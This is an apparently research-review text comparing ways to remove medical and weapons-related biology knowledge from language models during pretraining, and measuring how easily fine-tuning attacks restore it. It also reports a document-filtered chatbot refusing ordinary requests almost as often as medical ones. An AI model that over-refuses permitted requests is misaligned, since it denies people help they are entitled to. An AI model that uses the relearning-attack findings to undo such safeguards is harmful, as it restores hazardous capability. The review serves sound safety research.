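The two medical studies use a simpler test. The researchers act as the attacker and fine-tune each model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matches that of the unfiltered baseline. The relearning budget is the amount of text this takes. It should be small if the knowledge is only suppressed, because the weights already contain most of what the model needs, and larger if the knowledge is absent and has to come from the articles. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses relearning for the same purpose with Korean and arithmetic, on the grounds that fine-tuning is a strong way to bring out hidden abilities.

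The researchers measure how much medical text it takes to restore the knowledge, rather than whether it can be restored, because enough text can teach medicine to any model, including one that never had the knowledge. The *SoK* survey describes the same problem with a different attack, which optimises the numerical inputs to a model directly. That attack can produce knowledge the model has never seen, so its success does not show what unlearning left behind.

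Measures of this kind predate the medical studies. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), another survey, describes relearn time, the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index refines this measure by dividing it by the relearn time of a model trained without the data. A value near 1 indicates successful unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that information remains. Glarou and Jaggi similarly divide each budget by the budget for document filtering alone.

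The target loss also affects how well the test distinguishes between methods. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first used the original model's loss as the target, but most methods reached it within one pass through the data, so the test could not separate them. The medical studies use a similar target but count tokens rather than passes, which gives a finer scale. Even so, Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model reached the target after only two or three weight updates, so small differences between the weakest methods are not very informative.

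### Filtering compared with RMU

Rathi and Radford ran the test on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than document filtering, 3 times fewer than loss masking and 13 times fewer than token removal. It had by far the highest medical loss before fine-tuning, but its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. This would be expected if RMU had suppressed the knowledge and filtering had kept most of it out.

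The budgets also imply that token removal withstood about four times as much fine-tuning as loss masking, probably because a model still learns indirectly from masked words, which leaves an attacker less to restore.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering's advantage over RMU grows with scale. But as the models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the pretraining compute to reach the baseline by fine-tuning. This was true for every method, including token removal, and the share fell fastest for RMU.

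Glarou and Jaggi provide further evidence that a high loss before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of resistance to relearning. At 224 million parameters, a shared optimizer state raised the medical loss about three times as much as separate states did. Yet restoring the model with the shared state took only 2.47 times the budget needed after document filtering, compared with 3.35 times for the model with separate states.

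### What suppression adds

In their main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi compared four methods at four model sizes. As before, they combined RMU and suppression with document filtering, and used the removal version of token filtering by itself. The table gives the relearning budgets in millions of tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Model size | Document filtering | RMU | Token filtering | Suppression | Suppression ÷ document filtering |
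|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

Suppression took the most text to undo at every model size, and the gap widened as models grew. It took about 2.4 times as much text to undo as token filtering in the smallest model and about 9 times as much in the largest. RMU took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as document filtering at every size. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression in the largest model, so stronger treatment doesn't explain why it took more text to undo there. The amount of text needed to undo suppression rose unevenly, more than tripling between 224 and 521 million parameters, then growing by only a third when model size doubled again. With one pretraining run per model, it is hard to know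 whether that unevenness is real.

Suppressing medical knowledge more strongly raises the budget only up to a point. When Glarou and Jaggi increased the strength of suppression at each of the three smaller model sizes, the budget first rose with little harm to general performance, then levelled off while the general loss kept rising. The maximum budget was higher in larger models.

It is unclear what difference in the weights explains an attack budget 20 times that of document filtering. The document filter had already removed about 99% of the medical documents, so little medical knowledge was left for suppression to erase. Some of the extra budget must go towards reversing the suppression, since the largest model started with a very high PubMed loss. But the loss came down gradually, without the sudden drop seen after RMU, and stayed above that of the document-filtered model throughout the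 attack. Suppression may also have organised the weights in a way that makes medicine slower to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the resistance comes from less residual knowledge or from a different organisation of what the model knows.

If the weights do make medicine slower to learn, the relearning budget measures more than whether the knowledge is missing. A model could know as little medicine as one trained on filtered data and still take longer to teach. Deeb and Roger's test could help separate the explanations, but neither medical study controlled which facts appeared in the attacker's articles.

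### Why the studies rank RMU differently

Rathi and Radford report that RMU is easier to undo than document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi report that it is harder. They disagree mainly because they applied RMU to different things.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on the filtered corpus. An attacker has to undo RMU and also make up for the missing medical text, so they should need at least as large a budget as for filtering alone. Rathi and Radford do not state which model they started from, but they present RMU as an alternative to filtering, and that comparison makes sense only if they applied it to the unfiltered baseline. If so, the medical knowledge was still in the weights, and the attacker only had to undo RMU.

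On this reading, the two studies' results are fairly consistent. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, adding RMU to a filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to recover the knowledge by only about 0.04 to 0.05 million at every model size, less than half of what document filtering alone required. If undoing RMU on an unfiltered model takes similarly few tokens, RMU alone should be easier to reverse than filtering, as Rathi and Radford found. This is only a rough check, because the tokens needed to undo RMU and to relearn medicine may not simply add up.

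The studies differ in other ways that could matter, including the optimizers they used for their main models. But when Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at their two smallest sizes with AdamW, the optimizer Rathi and Radford used, RMU on a filtered model still had a larger budget than filtering alone. Changing the optimizer for RMU itself made little difference in their two largest models.

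Tuning is harder to rule out as a partial cause of the steep decline Rathi and Radford saw in RMU's resistance. They used the same RMU settings at every model size. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that made medicine hardest to relearn without too much general damage, and the best weight on the retain term fell from 125 in their smallest model to 1 in their largest. Rathi and Radford's fixed settings may therefore have suited some of their models better than others.

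The studies also differ on how much token removal helps. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a budget almost nine times that of document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi found a little over two times at 1.03 billion. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's looser threshold made their document filter remove more of the medical content, leaving less for token filtering to improve. The difference in model size may also contribute.

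Applying RMU to an unfiltered model protects it less than filtering would have, and applying it to a filtered model adds a little protection. Neither result suggests that RMU can replace filtering when attackers have the weights.

### A large multiple of a small budget

In every case, the amount of training text needed to restore the knowledge is too small to stop a determined attacker. Glarou and Jaggi brought every model back to the baseline's PubMed loss within the number of tokens they tested. For the largest model with suppression, this took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.010% of the text used in pretraining. Assuming 5,000 tokens per article, that is roughly 420 articles, compared with about 20 for document filtering alone.

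Fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as pretraining, so the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining tokens is also roughly the ratio of compute. If pretraining took ten days, an attacker with the same hardware could undo suppression in about a minute and a half. The attacker would also have to find good settings, but a hundred attempts of that length would take less than two and a half hours.

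Scale doesn't help the defender much by this measure. Suppression's budget grew about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the amount of pretraining text grew about ninefold. As a share of pretraining text, the budget was roughly 0.017%, 0.010%, 0.015% and 0.010%, in order of model size. For document filtering, the share fell steadily from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Suppression's advantage over filtering therefore grew largely because filtering's share fell much more than suppression's did.

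These budgets are also upper limits on what an attacker needs. Both pairs of researchers searched for the fine-tuning settings that restored the baseline's loss fastest, because a weak attack makes any defence look durable. But they tested only one general kind of attack, further training on medical articles, and someone with better data or a better method might need less. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that relearning takes more text after suppression, under the attacks and at the model sizes they tested.

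The multiples are still useful for comparing methods. A method that made relearning no harder than document filtering does would be a poor candidate for further work. A twentyfold increase from a simple change to pretraining is encouraging enough to justify developing the method further, but it does not yet justify releasing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without it.

### Whether a matched loss means regained skill

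A model can match the baseline on medical articles without matching it on medical questions, as the document-filtered model showed. Glarou and Jaggi checked this for all four methods at their three smaller sizes by measuring task loss when each model first matched the baseline on PubMed. The table shows the results at 521 million parameters, relative to the unfiltered baseline. The starting values differ slightly from those in the previous section because they come from the final version of each model instead of an average over four versions.

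| Method | Medical task loss before fine-tuning | Medical task loss at matched PubMed loss | General task loss at matched PubMed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 | +0.15 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 | +0.31 |
| RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 | +0.16 |
| Suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 | +0.71 |

None of the models had matched the baseline on medical questions. Each token of a correct answer was still about 5 times less probable after document filtering or RMU, and about 10 times less probable after token filtering or suppression. RMU was almost level with document filtering, so fine-tuning had removed nearly all of the effect that RMU added. Suppression kept more of its effect, but the suppressed model had also become worse at general questions. It was 0.78 behind the document-filtered model on medical questions and 0.56 behind on general ones. Much of its apparent medical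 disadvantage may therefore be a general decline.

The slight decline in the document-filtered model's medical answers is the most puzzling result. The model may have mostly learned the style of PubMed. At 521 million parameters, its PubMed loss began only 0.23 above the baseline's, and it closed the gap after training on about 120,000 tokens, or 24 articles of 5,000 tokens each. That seems far too little text to replace the medical knowledge the baseline gained from a whole corpus of web pages, but it could be enough to learn how research papers report methods and results. The baseline had no such extra training. It would be fairer to fine-tune the baseline on the same articles and check whether the filtered model still matched it.

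The PubMed loss therefore probably overstates how much skill an attacker has regained. A longer attack narrows some of the differences between methods. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models up to 0.08% of pretraining, which is 16 million tokens for the 1,030-million-parameter model. At the end, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but about as well as the token-filtered ones. Yet suppression had needed about nine times as much text as token filtering to reach the PubMed target at both sizes. The size of suppression's advantage over token filtering thus depends on whether one tests how well the models predict articles or how well they answer questions.

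An attacker might restore the ability to answer medical questions faster by training on questions with worked answers instead of research articles, but neither study tested this. Even a model restored to the baseline would not be good at medicine, because unfiltered models of this size are weak at it too. To find out how much text it takes to restore a useful ability, researchers would have to use models large enough to be good at medicine when trained on unfiltered data.

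## What the model must keep: biology, general ability and the power to refuse

A model with random weights knows no medicine, and an attacker would need a great deal of text to teach it any, but it can't do anything else either. A high medical loss and a large relearning budget are therefore useful only if the model keeps its other abilities. Developers also want the model to keep its ability to recognise medical questions and decline to answer them.

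### Tests at several distances from medicine

Both medical studies test biology, the closest subject, and then move outwards.

| What the model should keep | Rathi and Radford's tests | Glarou and Jaggi's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Loss on bioRxiv articles; biology questions in MMLU | Loss on bioRxiv abstracts; task loss on biology questions in MMLU |
| Other academic fields | Loss on arXiv and PhilPapers articles; other MMLU questions | Loss on arXiv abstracts and PhilPapers; task loss on other MMLU questions |
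| General web text | None | Loss on FineWeb-Edu documents that passed the filter |
| Following instructions | Answers to requests from Alpaca | None |

The archive arXiv holds papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and PhilPapers covers philosophy. Glarou and Jaggi group the general MMLU questions into 16 science and technology subjects (STEM) and 30 others (non-STEM), such as law and history. Their biology questions come from high school and college exams.

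Tests on subjects far from medicine can't replace tests on biology. Sharing an optimizer state, for example, severely damaged performance on biology but hardly affected performance on general web text. Within biology, at every model size in Glarou and Jaggi's study, suppression affected the bioRxiv subjects closest to medicine more than it affected the other biology tests.

Rathi and Radford prepared their biology articles differently, removing medical documents from the set and then medical tokens from the articles that remained. Their biology loss therefore leaves out passages about disease, where a medical filter should do the most damage. This makes sense if the aim is to measure unintended harm, but it makes their biology results look better than a test on whole articles would.

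To test instruction following, Rathi and Radford gave their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models about 3,000 requests from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. They first used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove the medical requests. They chose Alpaca because its phrasing is close to that of the health questions in HealthSearchQA, so a difference in results between the two sets should come from the subject rather than the wording. The filtered models' answers were very slightly worse than the baseline's, though this result comes from a single random seed.

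### Comparing methods on two losses

A filter that removes more medical knowledge usually also does more damage to knowledge of biology, so neither the loss on medicine nor the loss on biology is enough by itself to rank two filters. Researchers call one result a Pareto improvement on another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The table gives invented increases in loss for four filters.

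| Filter | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious document filter | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cautious token filter | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Aggressive document filter | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive token filter | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Token filtering is a Pareto improvement on document filtering when the two are compared at the same setting. The cautious token filter removes more medicine than the cautious document filter and does less damage to biology, and the aggressive token filter removes as much medicine as the aggressive document filter with less damage. Neither the cautious document filter nor the aggressive token filter is a Pareto improvement on the other, so their biology losses alone, 0.3 and 0.5, don't show that document filtering is gentler.

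Researchers can compare two methods, rather than just two filters, by running each method at many settings and plotting medical loss against biology loss. If one method has lower biology loss at every medical loss in the range tested, it Pareto dominates the other over that range.

### Token filtering against document filtering

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models of 521 million parameters. They set their token and document classifiers at a series of thresholds, so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a new model on each filtered corpus and measured its loss on medical and biology articles. Token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss.

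The likely reason is that a document filter has to discard a whole document to remove one medical passage. Much of the other text it discards is probably about biology, since a medical classifier is most likely to be unsure about that subject.

The comparison may favour token filtering slightly. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the biology test articles with the same labelling method they used to train the token classifier. If this method wrongly labels a biochemistry term as medical, token filtering stops the model from learning to predict it. The term is also missing from the test, so the test would miss some of the damage.

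Their exam results do not have this problem, because they left the exam questions whole. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered and document-filtered models did about equally well on the retained subjects in MMLU, even though token filtering had removed more medical ability according to two of the three medical tests. Neither kind of filtering had a visible effect on STEM or non-STEM subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores compared with the unfiltered baseline. When Rathi and Radford scored the base models by the loss on each possible answer, the filtered models again generally matched the baseline outside medicine.

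### Four methods at about 1 billion parameters

Glarou and Jaggi's largest models show why a biology result means little by itself. The table gives the increase in loss over the unfiltered baseline at 1,030 million parameters. The last three columns are for task losses. RMU and suppression are again added to document filtering.

| Method | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
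|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Document filtering made the model slightly better at predicting general web text. This is plausible because Glarou and Jaggi trained the filtered and unfiltered models for the same number of steps, so the filtered model was trained on more general text in place of the medical text.

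The methods damaged biology much more than general ability. Each token of a correct biology answer became about 1.6 times less probable after document filtering, 1.8 times after suppression, 2.7 times after token filtering and 3.1 times after RMU. Document filtering did the least damage to biology, but it also removed the least medicine. The methods can't be judged by biology alone, because leaving the model unchanged would preserve biology even better.

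Suppression did better than token filtering on both measures, raising the medical loss more and the biology loss less. RMU raised the medical loss more than suppression did but also did the most damage to biology, so neither of those two methods is better on both measures. The case for suppression over RMU rests mainly on the relearning budget, which was about 14 times as large for suppression.

These figures don't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford's result. Token filtering damaged biology more than twice as much as document filtering did, but it also raised the medical loss more than twice as much. A fair comparison would need a document filter aggressive enough to raise the medical loss by about 3, or a token filter mild enough to raise it by only 1.27. Glarou and Jaggi's results at this size include neither.

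The advantage of suppression over token filtering also depends partly on the settings. In the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and filtered more tokens than in the smaller ones, and both changes favour suppression on biology. At 521 million parameters, with their usual settings, the two methods damaged biology almost equally (0.70 for suppression and 0.72 for token filtering), while suppression raised the medical loss by 4.79, compared with 2.61 for token filtering. In the two smallest models, suppression damaged biology more than token filtering did.

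Most of the biology damage in the suppressed model seems to come from the underlying document filter. The filter alone raised the biology loss by 0.44, and suppression added only 0.15. The filter's threshold was loose, so it probably discarded much biology along with the medicine. By comparison, RMU added 0.69 to the biology loss.

### The ratio of biology damage to medical damage

Glarou and Jaggi also measure how selective a method is by dividing the increase in biology loss by the increase in medical loss. A lower ratio means more of the damage is to medical knowledge.

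The reported ratio for bioRxiv and PubMed text in the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, was 1.29 for document filtering and 1.11 for suppression of whole documents. Suppressing only medical tokens brought it as low as 1.04. All of these values are above 1, so the loss rose more on biology papers than on medical ones, which is a poor result for methods meant to target medicine.

The choice of texts may be part of the reason. The biology texts are abstracts, which pack many technical terms into a few sentences, whereas full medical articles contain more ordinary wording that any model can predict. The same loss of knowledge could therefore raise the average prediction error more on the abstracts. The ratio also seems to improve quickly with model size. In a separate experiment with the AdamW optimizer, Glarou and Jaggi's figures for suppression give a ratio of about 1.0 at 113 million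 parameters and 0.25 at 224 million.

Their task losses look more favourable. The next table shows the increase in loss on biology questions divided by the increase on medical questions.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 224 million | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
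| 1,030 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Suppression has the lowest ratio at every size, and it is the only method whose ratio falls steadily as models grow. Document filtering and token filtering have nearly the same ratios, even though token filtering raises the medical loss about twice as much. This is mildly encouraging for token filtering, because removing more of a subject tends to damage other abilities more for each further gain.

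The ratio is a poor substitute for the two losses. Suppose a method raises the biology loss by 3 and the medical loss by 30. Its ratio is 0.10, better than any in the table, but each token of a correct biology answer is now about 20 times less probable. A ratio of 0.14 also does not mean that the model lost 14% as much biology as medicine, because many of the medical answers are long passages and the biology answers are short exam options.

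A high medical loss can also make a ratio look good even if the loss is easy to reverse, and some of the biology damage is easy to reverse too. When fine-tuning had brought Glarou and Jaggi's 521-million-parameter RMU model back to the baseline's PubMed loss, its increase in biology loss had fallen from 1.12 to 0.67, almost exactly where the document-filtered model ended up.

The suppressed model's biology disadvantage instead grew from 0.80 to 1.18 during the same kind of fine-tuning, which took about ten times as much text. Some of this decline probably comes from training only on PubMed articles, since the document-filtered model's disadvantage also grew, from 0.42 to 0.66. Whatever the cause, teaching a suppressed model medicine may leave it weaker at biology than before.

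### What these tests leave out

Glarou and Jaggi tested on medical and general web documents, but not on the documents in between. They counted a document as medical if its classifier score put it in the most medical 5% of the corpus, and as general if it passed the filter that removes 20%. Based on the classifier's measured precision and recall, about 7 in 10 of the documents between these thresholds are not medical. These non-medical documents are the hardest for a medical classifier to distinguish from medicine, so a model that never trained on them may have lost more ability there than on the general web text that Glarou and Jaggi tested. The web tests can also miss damage in any subject that the classifier mislabels, because the same classifier sorted the test documents.

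Neither study gives a separate result for the health-related fields that its definition says the model should keep. Psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare all depend on medicine to some degree. A filtered model might read thousands of pages about depression but never learn what an antidepressant does to the body. MedMCQA includes questions on psychiatry and obstetrics, so getting worse at those subjects counts as successfully forgetting medicine, even though the model is supposed to keep them.

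Glarou and Jaggi left nutrition, human ageing and human sexuality out of all their MMLU groups because these subjects concern health. This avoids classifying them as medical or general, but the group results then don't show what happened to them. Psychology is among the 30 non-STEM subjects, where the average can easily hide a change in it. If the loss rose by 1.5 on two of 30 equally large subjects and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.1.

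An increase of 0.1 is too small to interpret with much confidence, since each model comes from a single pretraining run. The document-filtered models' loss on general questions differed from the baseline's by +0.03, −0.10, +0.01 and +0.03 at the four sizes. There is no obvious reason why filtering medicine should help with general questions only at 224 million parameters, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. The differences on biology are larger, but they are based on only 454 questions.

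Small models also have fewer abilities to lose. A model with 1 billion parameters can't plan a biology experiment or find the flaw in a research paper, even with unfiltered training data. Tests on small models therefore can't show whether removing medical knowledge would damage those abilities in a larger model.

### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

A model has to recognise a medical question to decline it, and a model trained on almost no medical text might not recognise one.

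In *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a personal post about racist text, Jeff Wu argued more broadly against relying on filters. If a developer removes racist documents from the corpus, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model may be able to write one from what it has learned about essays and similar claims. Wu preferred to keep the documents, so that the model learns about racism in pretraining, and then fine-tune it to argue against racist claims. Wu compared this to teaching a child about racism rather than sheltering them from it, but admitted that the analogy is very imperfect. Wu expected filtering to work less well as models became better at generalising.

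Experiments on toxic language gave this argument some support. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered toxic text out of two large corpora. In both cases, the models generated less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) did the opposite, adding posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content, to a clean corpus. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. But when the models were steered away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text ended up less toxic, up to a certain share.

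*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* explains this by proposing that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other things. The researchers found that probes could detect toxicity more accurately in such a model's activations, and a clearer representation should be easier to steer away from. On this account, filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model less toxic at first but harder to control.

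### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical knowledge causes the same problem. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions from HealthSearchQA in one sentence and to answer Alpaca requests normally. They then gave each model new questions from both collections and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which responses were refusals. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

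After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered baseline, which therefore refused at most half of them. The token-removal model was no more likely than the baseline to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the baseline, and it also answered the ordinary requests.

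Document filtering worked badly. The model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse but not which requests to refuse. A chatbot like this would turn away many people who wanted help with a recipe or a letter.

The poor result for document filtering depends partly on how the model expresses a refusal. Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment but trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then rarely refused ordinary requests, and it refused medical questions only slightly less often than the baseline. The model trained with token removal still refused medical questions much more often than the baseline. The advantage of token removal is therefore better established than the failure of document filtering.

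The experiment was also easier than the task a developer would face. The new questions came from the same two collections as the training examples, and the ordinary requests were about everyday subjects. Rathi and Radford did not report refusal rates on biology questions. Those rates would be the most informative measure of over-refusal, because biology is the subject most at risk from the filter. A model that refuses "What causes a blood clot?" and writes a birthday poem may still wrongly refuse "How do plant cells divide?"

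### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

A model can get better at recognising medical questions by not learning medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because the model only has to detect tokens it was not trained on, rather than identify the question as medical. After token removal, a word like "thrombus" would be unfamiliar but "birthday" would not, and refusal training could teach the model to refuse questions that look unfamiliar. An unfiltered model has trained on both words, so it has to learn the boundary around medicine from the refusal examples.

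This explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads "thrombus" and learns to use it as context, so the word is more familiar than it is after removal. The explanation fits document filtering less well. The document-filtered model has read less medicine than the baseline, so it should find medical questions at least somewhat less familiar, yet it did worse. Perhaps the medical words in the remaining documents made medicine familiar enough not to stand out but not familiar enough to recognise, though Rathi and Radford did not test this.

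The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. They used about 2 million labelled tokens, a quarter as many as they had used to train their pretraining filter. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered baseline. Token filtering put the small models at a disadvantage, but the gap closed as the models grew.

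The probes show that the filtered models' activations contain enough information to recognise medicine, but not that a model will use this information when it responds. For example, probes could pick out medical tokens in the document-filtered model's activations, but refusal training still failed to make that model respond selectively.

Sorting the questions by vocabulary would also test the explanation. A question about an "arterial thrombus" contains medical terms, but "Why does my arm go numb at night?" uses only common words. If unfamiliar tokens trigger the refusals, a token-filtered model should refuse the first question much more reliably than the second.

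### Recognising medicine without telling its fields apart

If filtered models recognise medicine only because it is unfamiliar, they should struggle to tell medical fields apart, since all of them are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes on the activations of their 61-million-parameter models, using neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, an online archive of health research. Probes on the token-filtered models separated papers in either field from non-medical text about as well as probes on the baseline did. They were substantially worse at telling the two fields apart than probes on either the baseline or the document-filtered models.

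This result helps reconcile the medical experiments with those on toxic language. Toxic sentences share their words with harmless ones, so the words remain in the training data even after a filter removes the toxic uses. Recognizing toxicity requires learning how the words are being used, which takes examples. Telling neurology from infectious disease similarly requires some knowledge of the removed subject, but separating medicine from everything else may require very little.

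The evidence on medical fields is limited because it comes from one pair of fields and from the smallest models in the study. When the probes separated medicine from other text, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed as the models got larger, and it might also narrow for medical fields. Rathi and Radford nevertheless conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. For example, a developer might want a model to tell someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, but to send someone with a mild fever to a pharmacist. A token-filtered model may have trouble responding differently if it represents both questions as unfamiliar in the same way.

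Fine distinctions also matter to people who use models for biology. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how selectively models refuse biology questions, describes two common approaches. Some developers have their models refuse broad categories of biological content, which blocks useful science, while others are more permissive and may let through information that helps with misuse. Token removal seems to suit the broad approach, because the model can learn to refuse everything in the removed subject. To refuse only some of it, a developer would have to define a narrower forget domain before pretraining or use a separate classifier that has learned the subject.

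## What results on medicine say about hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants to rely on the medical results when removing weapons-related knowledge has to make five assumptions:

1. A classifier can find hazardous text about as well as it finds medical text.
2. Removal still works when the subject is a much smaller share of the corpus.
3. The trends in small models continue in large ones.
4. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot help someone do harm.
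5. The closest legitimate science survives the removal.

Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions on other forget domains, including weapons-related biology, virology and viral proteins. They mostly filtered whole documents or sequences. None tried token filtering or suppression during pretraining on a hazardous subject, so the evidence that those methods improve on document filtering comes from medicine.

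### Finding the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for weapons-related biology from the papers that experts had labelled for WMDP-Bio. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the risk-related papers and kept 6,178 of them. Their simplest filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. A more selective version passes those documents to a classifier, which can return the harmless ones to the corpus. Building and running the full pipeline took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

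On a set of test documents, the list flagged 98% of the risk-related ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were risk-related. Glarou and Jaggi got almost the same recall and precision for medicine at their loose threshold (99% and 45%), which suggests that hazardous text is about as easy to find as medical text.

The match is partly due to the makeup of the test set, however. More than a third of O'Brien and colleagues' test documents were risk-related, and precision falls when the target is rarer. In the real corpus, the list flagged 8.4% of documents. Adding the classifier, set to remove only documents it rated more likely than not to be risk-related, reduced the share removed to 0.94%. If about 1% of the corpus is risk-related, at most 12% of the documents flagged by the list can be. Filtering with the list alone would then discard at least seven harmless documents for each risky one.

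The expert labels also came almost entirely from scientific papers, while a web corpus contains news, lectures and forum posts. To cover more styles, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams, and label about 75,000 web documents. A developer targeting more dangerous knowledge would probably have fewer examples to start from, because few people can recognise it and a collection of it would be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they filtered out, even though it was only proxy material.

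They also avoided having to define the forget domain by targeting the existing WMDP-Bio benchmark. The medical studies better show how hard that step is, since two teams with nearly the same definition seem to have labelled quite different amounts of text as medical.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Every filter misses some text. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Spanish stories, filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish text got through. Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains the model on the unwanted text but controls where the knowledge is stored.

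Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. In their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology. They then treated the articles in three ways:

| Articles | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that training changes |
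|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole model | Only the reserved parts |
| A random 10% of the others | The model without the reserved parts | Everything except the reserved parts |
| The remaining 90% of the others | The whole model | The whole model |

The first treatment stores biology knowledge in the reserved parts, and the second trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what those parts learned.

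The method can also handle biology articles that the classifier misses. If an article on enzymes has no biology label, the reserved parts still respond strongly to it because they already contain some biology, so most of what the model learns from it goes into them. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They measured it by leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

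On Wikipedia, SGTM gave a higher biology loss than filtering at any given loss on general subjects, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general loss. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to undo either SGTM or the stricter filter, compared with 85 million for the filter that removed only biology and 13 million for RMU.

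*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Deleting a subject's modules removes the model's knowledge of that subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared parts of the model and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module but updates the shared parts only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared parts learn to work with or without it.

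The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. When every document was labelled, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. The researchers then removed half the labels at random. The filter had to treat unlabelled documents as general text, while GRAM trained on them with all modules switched on.

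The measure was a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that the unfiltered baseline needed to match each model's loss. On the removed subjects, the ratio was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 after GRAM. GRAM therefore worked much better with missing labels, but the removal was still modest, equivalent to a compute slowdown of about 1.7 times.

These tests probably overstate how well both methods work, because the Spanish and GRAM experiments hid labels at random. A real classifier might miss nearly every document about one topic, such as a certain class of toxins, and the model would then be less likely to store that topic in the removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists data-dependent label errors as an open question.

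### A much smaller share of the corpus

Medicine is far more common in its corpus than the other forget domains are in theirs. The figures below use different units and come from different classifiers, so the comparison is only rough.

| Forget domain | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Medicine in FineWeb-Edu | 18% of documents |
| Biology in Wikipedia | 3.7% of tokens |
| Weapons-related biology | About 1% of documents, by the classifier's stricter setting |
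| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | About 0.25% of tokens each |
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% of entries |

If hazardous text makes up a smaller share of training data than medical text does, it could be easier to filter, since a developer can discard all of it, and much of the text around it, without running short of training data. Filtering could also have a smaller effect, because the unfiltered model learns less about the subject.

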